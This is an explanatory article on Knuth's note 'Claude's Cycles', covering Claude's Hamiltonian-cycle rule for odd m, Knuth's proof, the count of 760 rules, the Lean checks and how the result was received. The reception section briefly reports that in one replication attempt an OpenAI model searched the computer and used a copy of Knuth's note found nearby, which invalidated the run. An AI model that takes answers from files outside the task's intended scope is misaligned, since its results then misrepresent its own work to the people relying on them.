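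Knuth says that Stappers ran these tests and that the upper limit was 101. Faisal (2026) also credits Stappers in *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks*, a report on Knuth's Christmas lecture at Stanford on 3 December 2026. Some accounts credit Knuth instead, including *Claude's Cycles*, an interactive web guide that has the same title as Knuth's note and gives the upper limit as 99.

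Each successful test shows that the rule works for that value of m, but no finite number of tests covers every odd m. Stappers concluded that Claude had solved the problem for all odd m, and Knuth calls this conclusion reasonable. The rule has the same six cases at every size, so it would be surprising if it first failed beyond m = 101.

Still, a pattern can pass the first few tests and then fail. Knuth took the Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3 and extended each one to larger sizes by a fixed recipe. He found 16 whose extensions work at m = 5 but fail at m = 7.

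Knuth wrote that a rigorous proof "was still needed", and he had one by 2 March, three days after he heard the news. The main text of his note proves that cycle 0 is Hamiltonian, and an appendix outlines the arguments for cycles 1 and 2.

### One layer is enough

By the return-map argument, two visits to the same vertex in any layer would lead back to the same vertex of layer 0, so Knuth only needs to show that each cycle visits all m² vertices of layer 0 before it repeats one. The steps in between matter only for finding where each round of m steps ends.

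Because the coordinates wrap around at m, we can write −1 for m−1, −2 for m−2 and so on. Brackets keep the coordinates apart, so 0(−1)2 is the vertex with i = 0, j = m−1 and k = 2, which is 042 when m = 5. In layer 0 the three coordinates add up to a multiple of m, so any two of them determine the third.

### Cycle 0 moves through the grid in blocks

Cycle 0 bumps i only in layer 0, and only where j = m−1. For each value of i there is exactly one such vertex, i(−1)(1−i). Once cycle 0 reaches a vertex with a given i, it therefore keeps that i until it leaves this vertex, so its visits to vertices with that i are all consecutive.

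The exits also determine where the blocks begin. From i(−1)(1−i), cycle 0 bumps i and arrives at (i+1)(−1)(1−i), which is in layer 1. Block i therefore starts at i(−1)(2−i). For i = 0 this is 0(−1)2, so Knuth starts his listing for m = 5 at 042 instead of 000.

The table below shows that whole listing. The route runs left to right within each cell, down each column, and then to the top of the next column. Each cell starts in layer 1 and ends in layer 0.

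| i = 0 | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 042 002 012 022 023 | 141 101 111 121 131 | 240 200 210 220 230 | 344 304 314 324 334 | 443 444 440 441 401 |
| 024 034 044 004 000 | 132 142 102 112 122 | 231 241 201 211 221 | 330 340 300 310 320 | 402 403 404 400 410 |
| 001 011 021 031 032 | 123 133 143 103 113 | 222 232 242 202 212 | 321 331 341 301 311 | 411 412 413 414 424 |
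| 033 043 003 013 014 | 114 124 134 144 104 | 213 223 233 243 203 | 312 322 332 342 302 | 420 421 422 423 433 |
| 010 020 030 040 041 | 100 110 120 130 140 | 204 214 224 234 244 | 303 313 323 333 343 | 434 430 431 432 442 |

Each block has one entrance and one exit. Knuth must still show that cycle 0 visits all m of the block's layer-0 vertices before leaving. Because the rule treats i = 0 and i = m−1 as special, Knuth considers three kinds of block.

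#### The block i = 0

Cycle 0 enters at 0(−1)2, in layer 1. It bumps j once in each of the layers 1 to m−2. These m−2 bumps subtract 2 from j mod m, so the cycle reaches 0(−3)2 in layer m−1. There i = 0, so it bumps k and arrives at 0(−3)3 in layer 0. For m = 5, the steps are 042 → 002 → 012 → 022 → 023.

From a layer-0 vertex other than the exit, cycle 0 bumps k, then bumps j m−2 times, and then bumps k again. One round therefore raises k by 2 and lowers j by 2. From 023 the next round is

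023 → 024 → 034 → 044 → 004 → 000

and the complete list of layer-0 vertices in this block is 023, 000, 032, 014, 041. The last digit runs through 3, 0, 2, 4, 1.

This step of the proof needs m to be odd. Starting from 3 and adding 2 each time, k takes all m possible values before any value repeats, and the last is 1. At m = 101, for example, k goes through the odd numbers from 3 to 99, then 0, then the even numbers from 2 to 100, and finally 1. The vertex with k = 1 is the exit, 0(−1)1, so cycle 0 leaves the block only after visiting all m of the block's layer-0 vertices.

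If m is even, k starts odd and stays odd. It reaches 1 after only m/2 rounds, so cycle 0 leaves with half of the block's layer-0 vertices unvisited. At m = 4, the two unvisited vertices are 000 and 022, which lie on the separate eight-step loop traced earlier.

The argument for odd m relies only on m and 2 having no common factor. It also illustrates a kind of failure that tests alone could not rule out. If each round had raised k by 103 instead of 2, k would still have taken every value at every size up to m = 101. But at m = 103, k would have stayed the same from round to round.

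#### The blocks from i = 1 to i = m−2

In a middle block, i is neither 0 nor m−1, so cycle 0 bumps j in every layer except layer 0. From the entrance i(−1)(2−i) it makes m−1 of these bumps in a row, which lowers j by 1 and takes it to i(−2)(2−i) in layer 0. It then bumps k once, bumps j another m−1 times, and so on. Each round lowers j by 1 and raises k by 1, so the layer-0 vertices appear in this order:

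i(−2)(2−i), i(−3)(3−i), …, i0(−i), i(−1)(1−i)

Here j counts down from m−2 to 0 and then wraps to m−1, so it takes each of its m values once. The last vertex is again the exit. At m = 5, the block i = 1 visits 131, 122, 113, 104 and 140 in layer 0, and then cycle 0 bumps i, moving from 140 to 240. The block i = 2 visits 230, 221, 212, 203 and 244, and i = 3 visits 334, 320, 311, 302 and 343.

Steps of 1 run through all the values whether m is odd or even, so these blocks would be complete for even m too.

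The 2, 6 and 16 March revisions of Knuth's note misprint the last vertex of a middle block as i(m−i)(1−i) instead of i(m−1)(1−i). The two formulas agree when i = 1 but not in later blocks. For i = 2 and m = 5, the misprinted formula gives 234, which is in layer 4. Cycle 0 goes from there to 244, where the block ends, and then to 344. Knuth's next sentence lists the block's layer-0 vertices and ends with the correct one, so the misprint does not affect the proof.

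#### The block i = m−1

The last of the middle blocks leads to (−1)(−1)3, the entrance to the block i = m−1. At m = 5 this is 443. Cycle 0 now bumps k in layers 1 to m−2, where it had bumped j until now. In layer m−1 it still bumps j. From the entrance, m−2 bumps of k and one bump of j take it to (−1)01 in layer 0:

443 → 444 → 440 → 441 → 401

Each further round has m−1 bumps of k, the first in layer 0, and one bump of j, so it raises j by 1 and lowers k by 1. The layer-0 vertices are (−1)01, (−1)10, (−1)2(−1) and so on, up to (−1)(−1)2. At m = 5 they are 401, 410, 424, 433 and 442. Here j goes up from 0 to m−1, so again all m vertices appear and the exit comes last.

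From (−1)(−1)2, cycle 0 bumps i for the last time. This wraps i around to 0 and returns the cycle to 0(−1)2, where the first block began. Each of the m blocks contains m layer-0 vertices, so cycle 0 has visited all m² layer-0 vertices and is Hamiltonian.

We can check this against the totals given earlier for m = 5, where cycle 0 bumps j 80 times. Each round contains 3 bumps of j in the first block, 4 in each of the three middle blocks and 1 in the last. Over five rounds, that makes 15 + 60 + 5 = 80.

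### Cycle 1 and the shift between groups

Cycle 1 changes i much more often, so the visits to a given i no longer form a block. Knuth instead divides the layer-0 vertices into m groups of m in the order the cycle visits them.

A round that starts at the layer-0 vertex ijk begins with one bump of j and m−2 bumps of i, so it reaches the last layer with j raised by 1 and i lowered by 2. If the round started with any i other than 2, the final step raises k by 1 and the round ends at (i−2)(j+1)(k+1). If it started with i = 2, then i is 0 in the last layer, so the final step bumps j again and the round ends at 0(j+2)k.

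Number the groups a = 0, 1, …, m−1, and start group a at 0a(−a). Until i = 2, every round changes the coordinates in the same way, which gives this order:

0a(−a), (−2)(a+1)(1−a), (−4)(a+2)(2−a), …, 2(a−1)(−a−1)

The first coordinate goes down in steps of 2. Because m is odd, it takes all m values, ending at 2, before it would return to 0. The same arithmetic applied in the first block of cycle 0, but here it applies to every group.

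The round from the group's last vertex, 2(a−1)(−a−1), is the exceptional one. It raises j by 2 and leaves k as it was, so it ends at 0(a+1)(−a−1), the first vertex of group a+1. At m = 5, group 0 ends at 244 and the link to group 1 is

244 → 204 → 304 → 404 → 004 → 014

At 004, in the last layer, i is 0, so cycle 1 bumps j instead of k, which moves it into a new group. The usual bump of k would have returned it to 000 and closed the route after 25 steps. Without this exception, the same would happen for any odd m, because m ordinary rounds lower i by 2m and raise j and k by m each, and these changes are all 0 mod m.

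These are all the groups at m = 5:

| Group | Layer-0 vertices of cycle 1, in order |
|---|---|
| a = 0 | 000, 311, 122, 433, 244 |
| a = 1 | 014, 320, 131, 442, 203 |
| a = 2 | 023, 334, 140, 401, 212 |
| a = 3 | 032, 343, 104, 410, 221 |
| a = 4 | 041, 302, 113, 424, 230 |

No vertex appears twice. Within a group, all the values of i are different. Vertices in different groups with the same i are in the same position in their rows, and the value of j at that position rises by 1 modulo m from each group to the next. In the second position, for example, the table has 311, 320, 334, 343 and 302, where j runs through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0. The groups therefore contain all m² vertices of layer 0. The cycle returns to 000 from the last vertex of group m−1, so it is Hamiltonian.

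### Cycle 2 keeps j fixed for m rounds

For cycle 2, the vertices in each group share the same value of j. The rule has more cases here, and the group j = m−1 needs separate treatment.

Take a group with j other than m−1. An ordinary round starts and ends with a bump of i, and in between it bumps k m−2 times. It raises i by 2, lowers k by 2 and doesn't change j. If the group starts with i = 0, its order is

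0j(−j), 2j(−2−j), 4j(−4−j), …, (−2)j(2−j)

Again i changes in steps of 2, and since m is odd it takes all m values, ending with m−2. From that last vertex the bump in layer 0 makes i equal to m−1, so the middle layers now bump j instead of k. After m−2 of these bumps j has fallen by 2, and the final bump of i brings i back to 0. The round ends at 0(j−2)(2−j), the first vertex of the group for j−2. At m = 5, the link from the group j = 0 to the group j = 3 is

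302 → 402 → 412 → 422 → 432 → 032

In the group j = m−1, the first step of a round bumps k instead of i. An ordinary round then makes m−1 bumps of k and ends with one bump of i, so it raises i by 1 and lowers k by 1:

0(−1)1, 1(−1)0, 2(−1)(−1), …, (−1)(−1)2

These steps of 1 take i through all its values in the usual order, from 0 to m−1. At the last vertex i is already m−1. Cycle 2 bumps k in layer 0, then bumps j m−2 times and finally bumps i, which takes it to 0(−3)3. At m = 5 this is

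442 → 443 → 403 → 413 → 423 → 023

This link also lowers j by 2, from −1 to −3. So the cycle still goes from the group j = m−1 to the next group in the general pattern, even though it moves differently within the group j = m−1.

At m = 5 the five groups follow one another in this order:

| Group | Layer-0 vertices of cycle 2, in order |
|---|---|
| j = 0 | 000, 203, 401, 104, 302 |
| j = 3 | 032, 230, 433, 131, 334 |
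| j = 1 | 014, 212, 410, 113, 311 |
| j = 4 | 041, 140, 244, 343, 442 |
| j = 2 | 023, 221, 424, 122, 320 |

The proof for cycle 2 relies twice on m being odd. Steps of 2 have to reach every value of i within each group except j = m−1, and every value of j as the cycle moves from group to group. After m groups, j is 0 again and the cycle returns to 000, having visited all m² vertices of layer 0.

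All three cycles are therefore Hamiltonian for every odd m above 1. The direction strings guarantee that together they use each arc exactly once, so Claude's rule gives a decomposition for all these m. Kim Morrison soon confirmed this result with a computer-checked version of Knuth's proof.

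## Knuth's count of 760 similar rules

After proving that Claude's rule works, Knuth asked "for fun" how many similar rules exist and whether any are nicer. By 2 March he knew that exactly 760 decompositions of the same general kind work for every odd m above 1. He writes that Claude happened to find one of them "by deducing where to look".

Testing cannot show that a rule works at every size, so Knuth reduced the question to m = 3, where the graph has 27 vertices and a computer can list every Hamiltonian cycle.

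### Extending a cycle from m = 3

Knuth's recipe extends a Hamiltonian cycle at m = 3 to any larger odd m. At each vertex IJK of the larger grid, we bump the coordinate that the small cycle bumps at a corresponding vertex ijk. To find ijk, we first compute the layer number S = (I+J+K) mod m. We then convert I, J and S to i, j and s by keeping 0 as 0, changing m−1 to 2, and changing everything between to 1. Finally, k is (s−i−j) mod 3.

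Knuth gives the example of vertex 301 at m = 5. Here I = 3 becomes 1, J = 0 stays 0, and S = 4 becomes 2. So k = 2−1−0 = 1, and the small vertex is 101. The vertex after 301 is 401, 311 or 302, depending on whether the small cycle goes from 101 to 201, 111 or 102. Claude's cycle 0 goes from 101 to 111, so its extension goes from 301 to 311, as the rule requires.

The recipe never shrinks K directly, because that could move a vertex to the wrong kind of layer. For example, when m = 5, 112 is in the last layer. Shrinking each coordinate separately would give 111, which is in layer 0 of the small grid, while the recipe gives 110, which is in the last layer.

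Many vertices can shrink to the same vertex. At m = 5, the vertices 103, 202 and 301 all shrink to 101. Of the 125 vertices, 27 shrink to 112, where i, j and s are all 1. At m = 101, the direction at 112 determines the direction at 94% of the vertices.

Knuth calls a Hamiltonian cycle at m = 3 generalizable if its extension is Hamiltonian for every odd m. The three cycles from Claude's rule are generalizable because their extensions are the cycles the rule gives at every size.

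### A cycle that fails at m = 5

Most Hamiltonian cycles at m = 3 are not generalizable. Knuth's example is the one that comes first in lexicographic (dictionary) order. It visits the vertices in this order, row by row, and then returns to 000:

| | |
|---|---|
| i = 0 | 000 001 002 012 010 011 021 022 020 |
| i = 1 | 120 100 101 111 121 122 102 112 110 |
| i = 2 | 210 211 212 222 220 221 201 202 200 |

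Its extension to m = 5 returns to 000 after 75 steps instead of 125. The route visits all 25 vertices with i = 0 and all 25 with i = 4, but only 10 with i = 1, 5 with i = 2 and 10 with i = 3.

The problem comes from vertex 110, the only place where the small cycle moves from i = 1 to i = 2. At m = 5, nine vertices shrink to 110, three for each i from 1 to 3. For i = 1 they are 112, 121 and 130. The route reaches 121 first and moves on to 221, leaving 15 vertices with i = 1 unvisited. Claude's cycle 0 avoids this problem because, at every size, it has only one exit for each value of i.

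The failed extension also has collisions. For example, 112 and 202 both lead to 212, although none of these three vertices lies on the 75-step route.

Knuth reports 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles at m = 3. Of these, 1,012 give Hamiltonian cycles at m = 5, and 996 do so at both m = 5 and m = 7. He states that these 996 extend to every odd m, which would make them the only generalizable cycles.

### Claude-like rules

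Knuth calls a decomposition into three cycles Claude-like if its direction strings depend only on whether each of i, j and s is 0, m−1 or neither. Such a rule can distinguish up to 27 cases, because each of the three numbers has three possibilities, but Claude's rule needs only six.

At m = 3, "neither" can only mean 1, so each of the 27 cases contains exactly one vertex, and choosing a string for every case is the same as choosing one for every vertex. Any decomposition at m = 3 therefore defines a Claude-like rule for larger m, although the rule may fail there.

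Knuth proved that a Claude-like decomposition is valid for all odd m above 1 if and only if each of the three routes it defines at m = 3 is generalizable.

The proof relies on the fact that following a Claude-like rule at a larger size gives the same routes as extending its three small routes by the recipe. If the rule is valid for all odd m, the small routes and all their extensions are Hamiltonian, so the small routes are generalizable. Conversely, if the small routes are generalizable, the rule gives three Hamiltonian cycles at every odd m. As with Claude's rule, the direction strings ensure that these cycles together use each arc exactly once.

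Counting the valid rules therefore means finding every set of three generalizable cycles that together use all 81 arcs at m = 3.

### Finding cycles that fit together

Knuth treated this as an exact cover problem. His paper *Dancing Links* defines such a problem as choosing rows from a table of 0s and 1s so that each column has exactly one 1 among the chosen rows. In its seven-column example, one row has 1s in columns 3, 5 and 6, another in columns 1 and 4, and a third in columns 2 and 7, so these three rows together solve the problem.

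For the grid at m = 3, each column represents one of the 81 arcs and each row represents one of the 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles, with a 1 in the column for each arc the cycle uses. A solution consists of three rows, one for each cycle in a decomposition.

*Dancing Links* uses a backtracking search that picks a column, tries each row with a 1 in that column, and deletes all rows that conflict with the one it is trying. It then repeats this on what is left. Here, we could start with the arc from 000 to 100. All arcs of the digraph are alike, so a third of the cycles use this arc, giving 3,834 candidates for the first cycle. We choose one, discard every cycle that shares an arc with it, and choose a second cycle from the rest. The attempt succeeds only if the 27 unused arcs form a third cycle.

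Knuth reports that the full problem has 4,554 solutions. When he allowed only the 996 generalizable cycles, 760 solutions remained, or about one in six.

| What Knuth counted at m = 3 | Number |
|---|---|
| Hamiltonian cycles | 11,502 |
| Cycles that extend to m = 5 | 1,012 |
| Cycles that extend to both m = 5 and m = 7 | 996 |
| Decompositions into three Hamiltonian cycles | 4,554 |
| Decompositions that use only the 996 cycles | 760 |

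By comparison, the grid at m = 2 has only twelve Hamiltonian cycles. Park (2026), in *Hamilton Decompositions of Equal-Side Directed Tori*, notes that any three of them include two that share an arc, so no decomposition exists at that size.

### How special is Claude's rule?

The cycles in an exact cover are not numbered, so each of the 760 decompositions corresponds to six assignments of direction strings. In total, 4,560 of the 6²⁷ possible assignments succeed, so a random guess would work about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ tries.

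But among assignments that already work at m = 3, success is common. Claude had a decomposition for m = 3 by exploration 18. Someone who knew Knuth's recipe could take decompositions of that size at random, extend each to m = 5 and m = 7, and expect one to pass after about six attempts. Claude didn't have the recipe, so it spent much of its search finding out which features of a small solution would carry over to larger grids.

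One in six is a surprisingly large share, given that fewer than one in eleven of the individual cycles are generalizable. If the three cycles in a decomposition were independent, we would expect only about three of the 4,554 decompositions to pass. But the cycles are not independent. Three arcs enter each vertex, and if two of the extended cycles each use exactly one of them, the third cycle gets the remaining one. So if two extensions have no collisions, neither does the third.

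Some of the 760 decompositions are also essentially the same. If we replace `j == m-1` by `j == 0` in the first test of Knuth's program, we get another valid Claude-like rule. Its routes are the old ones with j raised by 1 and k lowered by 1 at every vertex, which keeps every vertex in its layer. Exchanging i and j throughout also gives a valid rule. We can make either change or both, so Claude's rule accounts for at least four of the 760.

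### What Knuth proves and what he reports

Knuth proves the theorem but gives the numbers without the computations behind them. *Programs to Read*, his public list of programs, includes one that finds all Hamiltonian cycles of a digraph and another that solves exact cover problems, but none written for this count. No one seems to have published an independent recount, although the small grid would make one fairly easy.

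The larger gap is the step from m = 5 and m = 7 to all odd m. Knuth describes the generalizable cycles as "a larger class of cycles for which such proofs exist", meaning proofs like the one for Claude's cycle 0. He doesn't give those proofs or a single argument that covers all 996.

The computation alone establishes an upper limit. A cycle that fails at m = 5 or m = 7 is not generalizable, so if the counts are right, at most 996 cycles are generalizable and at most 760 Claude-like decompositions work for all odd m. Claiming exactly 760 also requires knowing that none of the 996 cycles fails at a larger m.

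Checking m = 5 is at least enough to rule out collisions at every larger size. A route can enter a vertex by a bump of i, j or k, and which of these bumps the cycle makes depends on the layer and on how i−1, i, j−1 and j shrink. The pair i−1, i can shrink to (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) or (1, 2), and so can the pair j−1, j. All 16 combinations occur at m = 5, and larger grids add no new ones, so an extension that enters every vertex exactly once at m = 5 does so at every larger size. At m = 3 the pair (1, 1) never occurs, which is why the lexicographically first cycle can work there and still have collisions at m = 5.

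So the 16 cycles that pass at m = 5 but fail at m = 7 have no collisions at m = 7 and must fail by splitting into separate loops. Knuth's note doesn't show that the other 996 never split this way for larger odd m.

Some of the 760 rules have individual published proofs. Besides Knuth's proof for Claude's rule, *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* proves that another rule on the list works for all odd m. Park proves the same for a rule that tests whether k is 0 in layers 0 and 1. Lowering i by 1 at every vertex turns those layers into m−1 and 0, and then exchanging j and k makes his rule Claude-like too.

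### Symmetry

The digraph is unchanged if we rotate its coordinates so that ijk becomes jki. Rotating any valid decomposition therefore gives another valid decomposition of the same grid. But Claude-like rules test only i, j and s, not k, so a rotated decomposition at m = 3 may no longer extend to larger sizes by Knuth's recipe.

Knuth was surprised to find that 136 of the 760 remain generalizable under this rotation. A rule that tests only j and s does, for example, because the rotated rule tests only i and s. None of the 760 remains generalizable under both this rotation and the opposite one, from ijk to kij. So no decomposition on the list is unchanged when the coordinates rotate, because it would then remain generalizable under both.

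The recipe treats i and j alike, so exchanging them turns the survivors of one rotation into the survivors of the other. Another 136 therefore survive the opposite rotation, which leaves 488 that survive neither. Claude's decomposition is one of these 488. After the first rotation, the extension of cycle 0 to m = 5 enters 124 from both 024 and 114. After the opposite rotation, it enters 024 from both 014 and 424.

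Knuth also looked among the 760 for a decomposition "nicer" than Claude's. The several he examined behaved somewhat differently, but none struck him as an improvement. He had not gone through the whole list, and he later learned that number 369, which a correspondent known as "Exocija" had found independently, was simpler to compute.

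## How the note was revised, machine-checked and received

Knuth dated *Claude's Cycles* 28 February 2026, posted it on his Stanford web page and kept revising it for a little over two weeks. On his announcements page, *Recent News*, he calls it an "unpublication", a word he also uses for a note he wrote in 2020 (Knuth, 2026).

| Revision | Length | Contents or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 5 pages | The search, the rule, the proof and the count of 760 |
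| 6 March | 6 pages | Postscripts on even m, the machine check and a simpler rule; a repaired C program |
| 16 March | 6 pages | The correct range in the rule for cycle 1; small changes of wording |

The C program in the 2 March revision of Knuth's note doesn't compile, because two of its lines lack a closing bracket. Knuth had fixed both by 6 March, but he didn't correct a misprint in the rule for cycle 1 until 16 March. Followed literally, the misprinted rule bumps i in every layer except layer 0, where it bumps j. The route then never changes k, and from 000 it closes after m² steps, or 25 at m = 5. The program and the proof both use the correct rule.

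Knuth revised the note by adding new material at the end and left the earlier pages almost unchanged. The main text of the 16 March revision still describes the problem as open for even m, and he reports only on the last page that others have settled that case. He closes by asking readers to work on the topic with one another and not to write to him about it, because he must get back to his book. The president of TUG, the user group for Knuth's typesetting system TeX, passed this request on to its members. Knuth doesn't seem to have revised the note since.

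### The check in Lean

Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, had put a Lean version of Knuth's proof online by 4 March, two days after the revision that contains the proof. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Knuth heard about Morrison's version from Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes Lean. In one of the postscripts, Knuth writes that he was glad to have it because "I've been getting more errorprone lately."

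Formalizing a proof means writing the definitions, the theorem and the argument in Lean's language. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Stappers had to run Claude's program separately for each of his 50 grids, but m can remain a variable in a Lean proof, so a single check covers every odd m above 1.

Lean can't tell whether the theorem expresses the problem its author had in mind, so people still have to read the definitions. Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, has an entry on Knuth's note that shows what such definitions look like. The entry defines the same digraph as Knuth's note and represents a Hamiltonian cycle as a function σ that sends each vertex to the next one on the route. This function must meet four conditions:

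- σ is a permutation, so no two vertices lead to the same vertex.
- There is an arc from every vertex v to σ(v).
- σ forms a single cycle.
- σ moves every vertex.

In Lean's mathematical library, a permutation can count as a single cycle even if it leaves some points in place, and the last condition excludes this. The condition is redundant for m above 1, because no arc leads from a vertex to itself. A decomposition consists of three such permutations, with every arc belonging to exactly one.

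Leaving out a condition could make the theorem far too easy to prove. Without the requirement of a single cycle, for example, the string 012 at every vertex would count as a solution, although its routes split into short loops. Lean would still accept a correct proof of this weaker theorem.

The entry's introduction mentions Claude's construction, but the formal statement for odd m concerns only whether three suitable permutations exist. Morrison's theorem is about the rule itself, and Knuth describes it as a formalization of "my proof that Claude's construction is correct". Proving that the rule works also proves that a decomposition exists, since the rule supplies the three permutations.

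Formal Conjectures has separate statements for odd m, for m = 2 and for larger even m. In May 2026 it still listed the last case as open, two months after Knuth reported a solution. The entry may be based on the 2 March revision, or on the sentence about even m that Knuth left in the main text.

Mikito Iwamasa made a second formalization in mid-March with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had found the rule. A second formalization gives some protection against a badly stated theorem, since two people who write their definitions separately are less likely to make the same mistake. AI Beat (2026), a website about AI, argues that a proof assistant such as Lean "removes Knuth's fallibility from the permanent record". That is a fair description for the proof that the rule works, but checking that proof does not check Knuth's count of 760 rules, which depends on computer searches and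 on his claim that 996 small cycles extend to every odd m.

### Who solved the problem?

Knuth begins the note by announcing that Claude has solved an open problem of his. On 3 March, konne88 objected in the Hacker News thread *Claude's Cycles [pdf]* that this introduction was misleading. Claude, konne88 said, had generated various example solutions, which Knuth then generalised by hand into a formal proof.

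Claude generated examples during the search, including the annealing solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8. But the program from exploration 31 was already general, and Stappers ran it in all his tests. Knuth's C version simplifies that program without extending it to new sizes. Knuth generalised the type of rule, going from Claude's one solution to a class of 760. He also proved that Claude's rule never fails for odd m.

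Several people in the Hacker News discussion credited Claude with the solution and Knuth with the proof. One of them suggested that Knuth thought the rule was interesting and the proof boring, but Knuth writes that constructing the proof "turns out to be quite interesting".

Whether Claude "solved" the problem depends partly on what Knuth had asked for. He wanted a general decomposition for all m above 2, and a correct rule would meet that request even without a proof. But Claude's rule covers only odd m, and Knuth doesn't mention this restriction in his opening paragraph. A reader who stopped there would think Claude had solved the whole problem, so it is somewhat fair to call the introduction misleading, though not for the reason konne88 gave.

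Claude's only evidence that the rule worked was tests on small grids. AI Beat asserts that Claude could not have written Knuth's theorem about which rules extend to every odd m. Stappers's session doesn't show whether it could have, because he asked for a construction and, once Claude had found one for odd m, asked it to continue with even m, where it eventually got stuck. Within days, other people working with GPT and Claude models obtained proofs for related rules, so a proof of this kind was probably within reach of language models at the time.

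Readers also disagreed about how much Stappers had contributed. One summary in the thread credited Claude's success to "careful human guidance". Another reader replied that restarting the model and reminding it to keep notes was more like the work of a manager who checks in now and then. Knuth uses the words "guidance/coaching" and credits Stappers with the "gumption" to put the question to Claude.

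Stappers's insistence on the log may have mattered more than the comparison with a manager suggests. Claude found the decisive pattern by going back to a solution from ten explorations earlier, which it might not have been able to do without a written record. Still, Claude noticed the pattern and turned it into a rule by itself.

One commenter dismissed the result as something from Claude's training data, without naming a source. This is hard to believe given the log, which shows that Claude spent 29 explorations on other ideas, several of which could never have worked, and reached the rule by studying one of its own solutions. Knuth had not found a solution in the literature. He later learned of a relevant paper he had missed, by Darijani and colleagues on pairs of Hamiltonian paths, but he notes that it doesn't solve the decomposition problem.

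Another Hacker News user, lhl, tried to repeat the search with several models. The first attempt was invalid because an OpenAI model got stuck, searched the computer and found a copy of Knuth's note in a nearby folder. The user then reran the models without access to the note. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex found other solutions for odd m from 5 upwards. Claude Opus 4.6 tried more approaches but had no comparable success. The results suggest that Claude could easily have missed the rule in Stappers's session, and that other models of the time could also solve the odd case. They don't show which model is better at such problems, because each had essentially one run.

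### Knuth's change of mind

Knuth had not expected to be impressed. A Hacker News reader recalled his earlier correspondence about the language model GPT-4 with Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the Mathematica software, in which Knuth said he would leave research on such systems to others and devote his own time to concepts that were "authentic and trustworthy".

Knuth writes in *Claude's Cycles* that he will have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". He calls the discovery a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and Claude's plan of attack "quite admirable". His final verdict, "definitely an impressive success story", comes directly after his account of how Claude failed on even m. By then, according to Stappers, it could no longer write and run its test programs correctly. Knuth evidently didn't think this failure detracted much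 from the result for odd m. He also says that he is better qualified to write the stories in his own book than stories about language models.

On his news page, Knuth describes the episode as the first time "AI" (the quotation marks are his) greatly surprised him. He reported three more surprises in May 2026, when GPT-5.4, coached by Stappers and Tomas Rokicki, found improvements to *Signed Skeletons*, his 2020 note. Another correspondent, Soojin Nam, used Claude to find a serious bug in SPIDERS, a program Knuth had put online as an especially instructive example.

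### The December lecture

Knuth returned to the subject on 3 December 2026 in his 30th annual Christmas lecture at Stanford, "Claude and The Art of Computer Programming". His abstract, in Stanford University's *Donald Knuth's Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), describes the new tools as "unthinkable five years ago and unreliable a year ago" but now becoming "amazingly helpful". He promised to explain the current state of affairs from his experience writing new parts of *The Art of Computer Programming* and revising the old ones.

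Stanford made the recording private after the livestream and plans to release it later, so the details here come from people who reported on the event. According to Faisal, Knuth told the story of the Hamiltonian cycles much as he had in March. He also showed a printout of a rebuke he had once sent to Wolfram, who had asked him to debug a program written by a GPT model. Knuth said that he, like most people, had felt the world shift under his feet in December 2025, about two months before Stappers gave Claude the problem.

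Much of the lecture was about mistakes in Knuth's books. Around May, readers who use AI had begun sending him far more error reports, first with 17 errors in a single message, then 91, then more than 200. He received as many as 300 reports on some days. Knuth said that one AI agent had found a deeper error in one of his proofs and suggested a fix. Others had sent unsolicited answers to research questions in his books. He only wished that people had found the errors earlier.

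Knuth had already announced that he would put aside any error report submitted after 25 November until he had published an updated list of known errors for the book in question, according to a notice described in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026). Most of the recent reports he sampled concerned mistakes that other readers had already pointed out. He still wants to check every correction himself, although he has less and less time for it. hiblick (2026), who watched the lecture, points out in *Donald Knuth, Near The End* that Knuth has been working on the series since 1962 and has yet to start on volumes five, six and seven.

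## A shorter explanation, and a simpler rule

Knuth's proof follows each cycle from vertex to vertex. A shorter argument uses only layer 0, treating the movement there as a counter with two dials, and also shows why m has to be odd. SangHyun Park of Yonsei University described this method in his March 2026 paper on the three-dimensional torus.

### Return maps and the odometer

A cycle's return map sends each vertex of layer 0 to the vertex of layer 0 reached m steps later. Each loop of the cycle becomes one loop of the return map, with one vertex for every m steps, so the cycle is Hamiltonian exactly when the return map is a single loop through all m² vertices of layer 0.

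Exocija, the correspondent who found rule number 369 on Knuth's list, had applied the same lemma to Knuth's problem by 6 March, before Park. *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), which GPT-5.4 Pro wrote that day for even m, also uses three return maps on layer 0. Park adds a standard form, the odometer, to compare the return maps with.

The mileage counter in a car has a dial that moves all the time and another that moves once per turn of the first. Park's version has two dials, u and v, each with the values 0 to m−1. One tick raises u by 1, and if u was 0 before the tick, it raises v by 1 as well. With m = 3 and the dials written as (u, v), the odometer runs through

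(0,0) → (1,1) → (2,1) → (0,1) → (1,2) → (2,2) → (0,2) → (1,0) → (2,0) → (0,0)

The odometer is a single cycle for every m, odd or even. Since u goes round once every m ticks, the odometer can return to its starting position only after a multiple of m ticks. Each round of u raises v by 1, so v returns to its starting value only after a multiple of m rounds. The first return therefore comes after m² ticks, and since there are only m² positions, the odometer has visited all of them.

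Park also proves a more general criterion. Suppose a map changes one coordinate, the clock, by a fixed amount d at every step, and changes the other by an amount that depends only on the clock's current value. If d has no common factor with m, the clock takes all m values before it repeats. Let Δ be the total change in the second coordinate over those m steps. The map then splits into g loops, where g is the greatest common divisor of Δ and m, so it is a single cycle exactly when g is 1. In the odometer, both d and Δ are 1.

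### Claude's rule in three formulas

Write the layer-0 vertices as (i, j), since k is then −i−j. Let [P] stand for 1 if the statement P holds and for 0 if it doesn't, so that i + [j=−1] means i+1 where j is m−1 and i everywhere else. To find a return map, one adds up the bumps a cycle makes in layer 0, in the m−2 middle layers and in the last layer. For Claude's rule the results are:

| Cycle | Where one round takes (i, j) |
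|---|---|
| 0 | (i', j+d), where i' = i+[j=−1], and d is −2 if i' = 0, +1 if i' = −1, and −1 otherwise |
| 1 | (i−2, j+1+[i=2]) |
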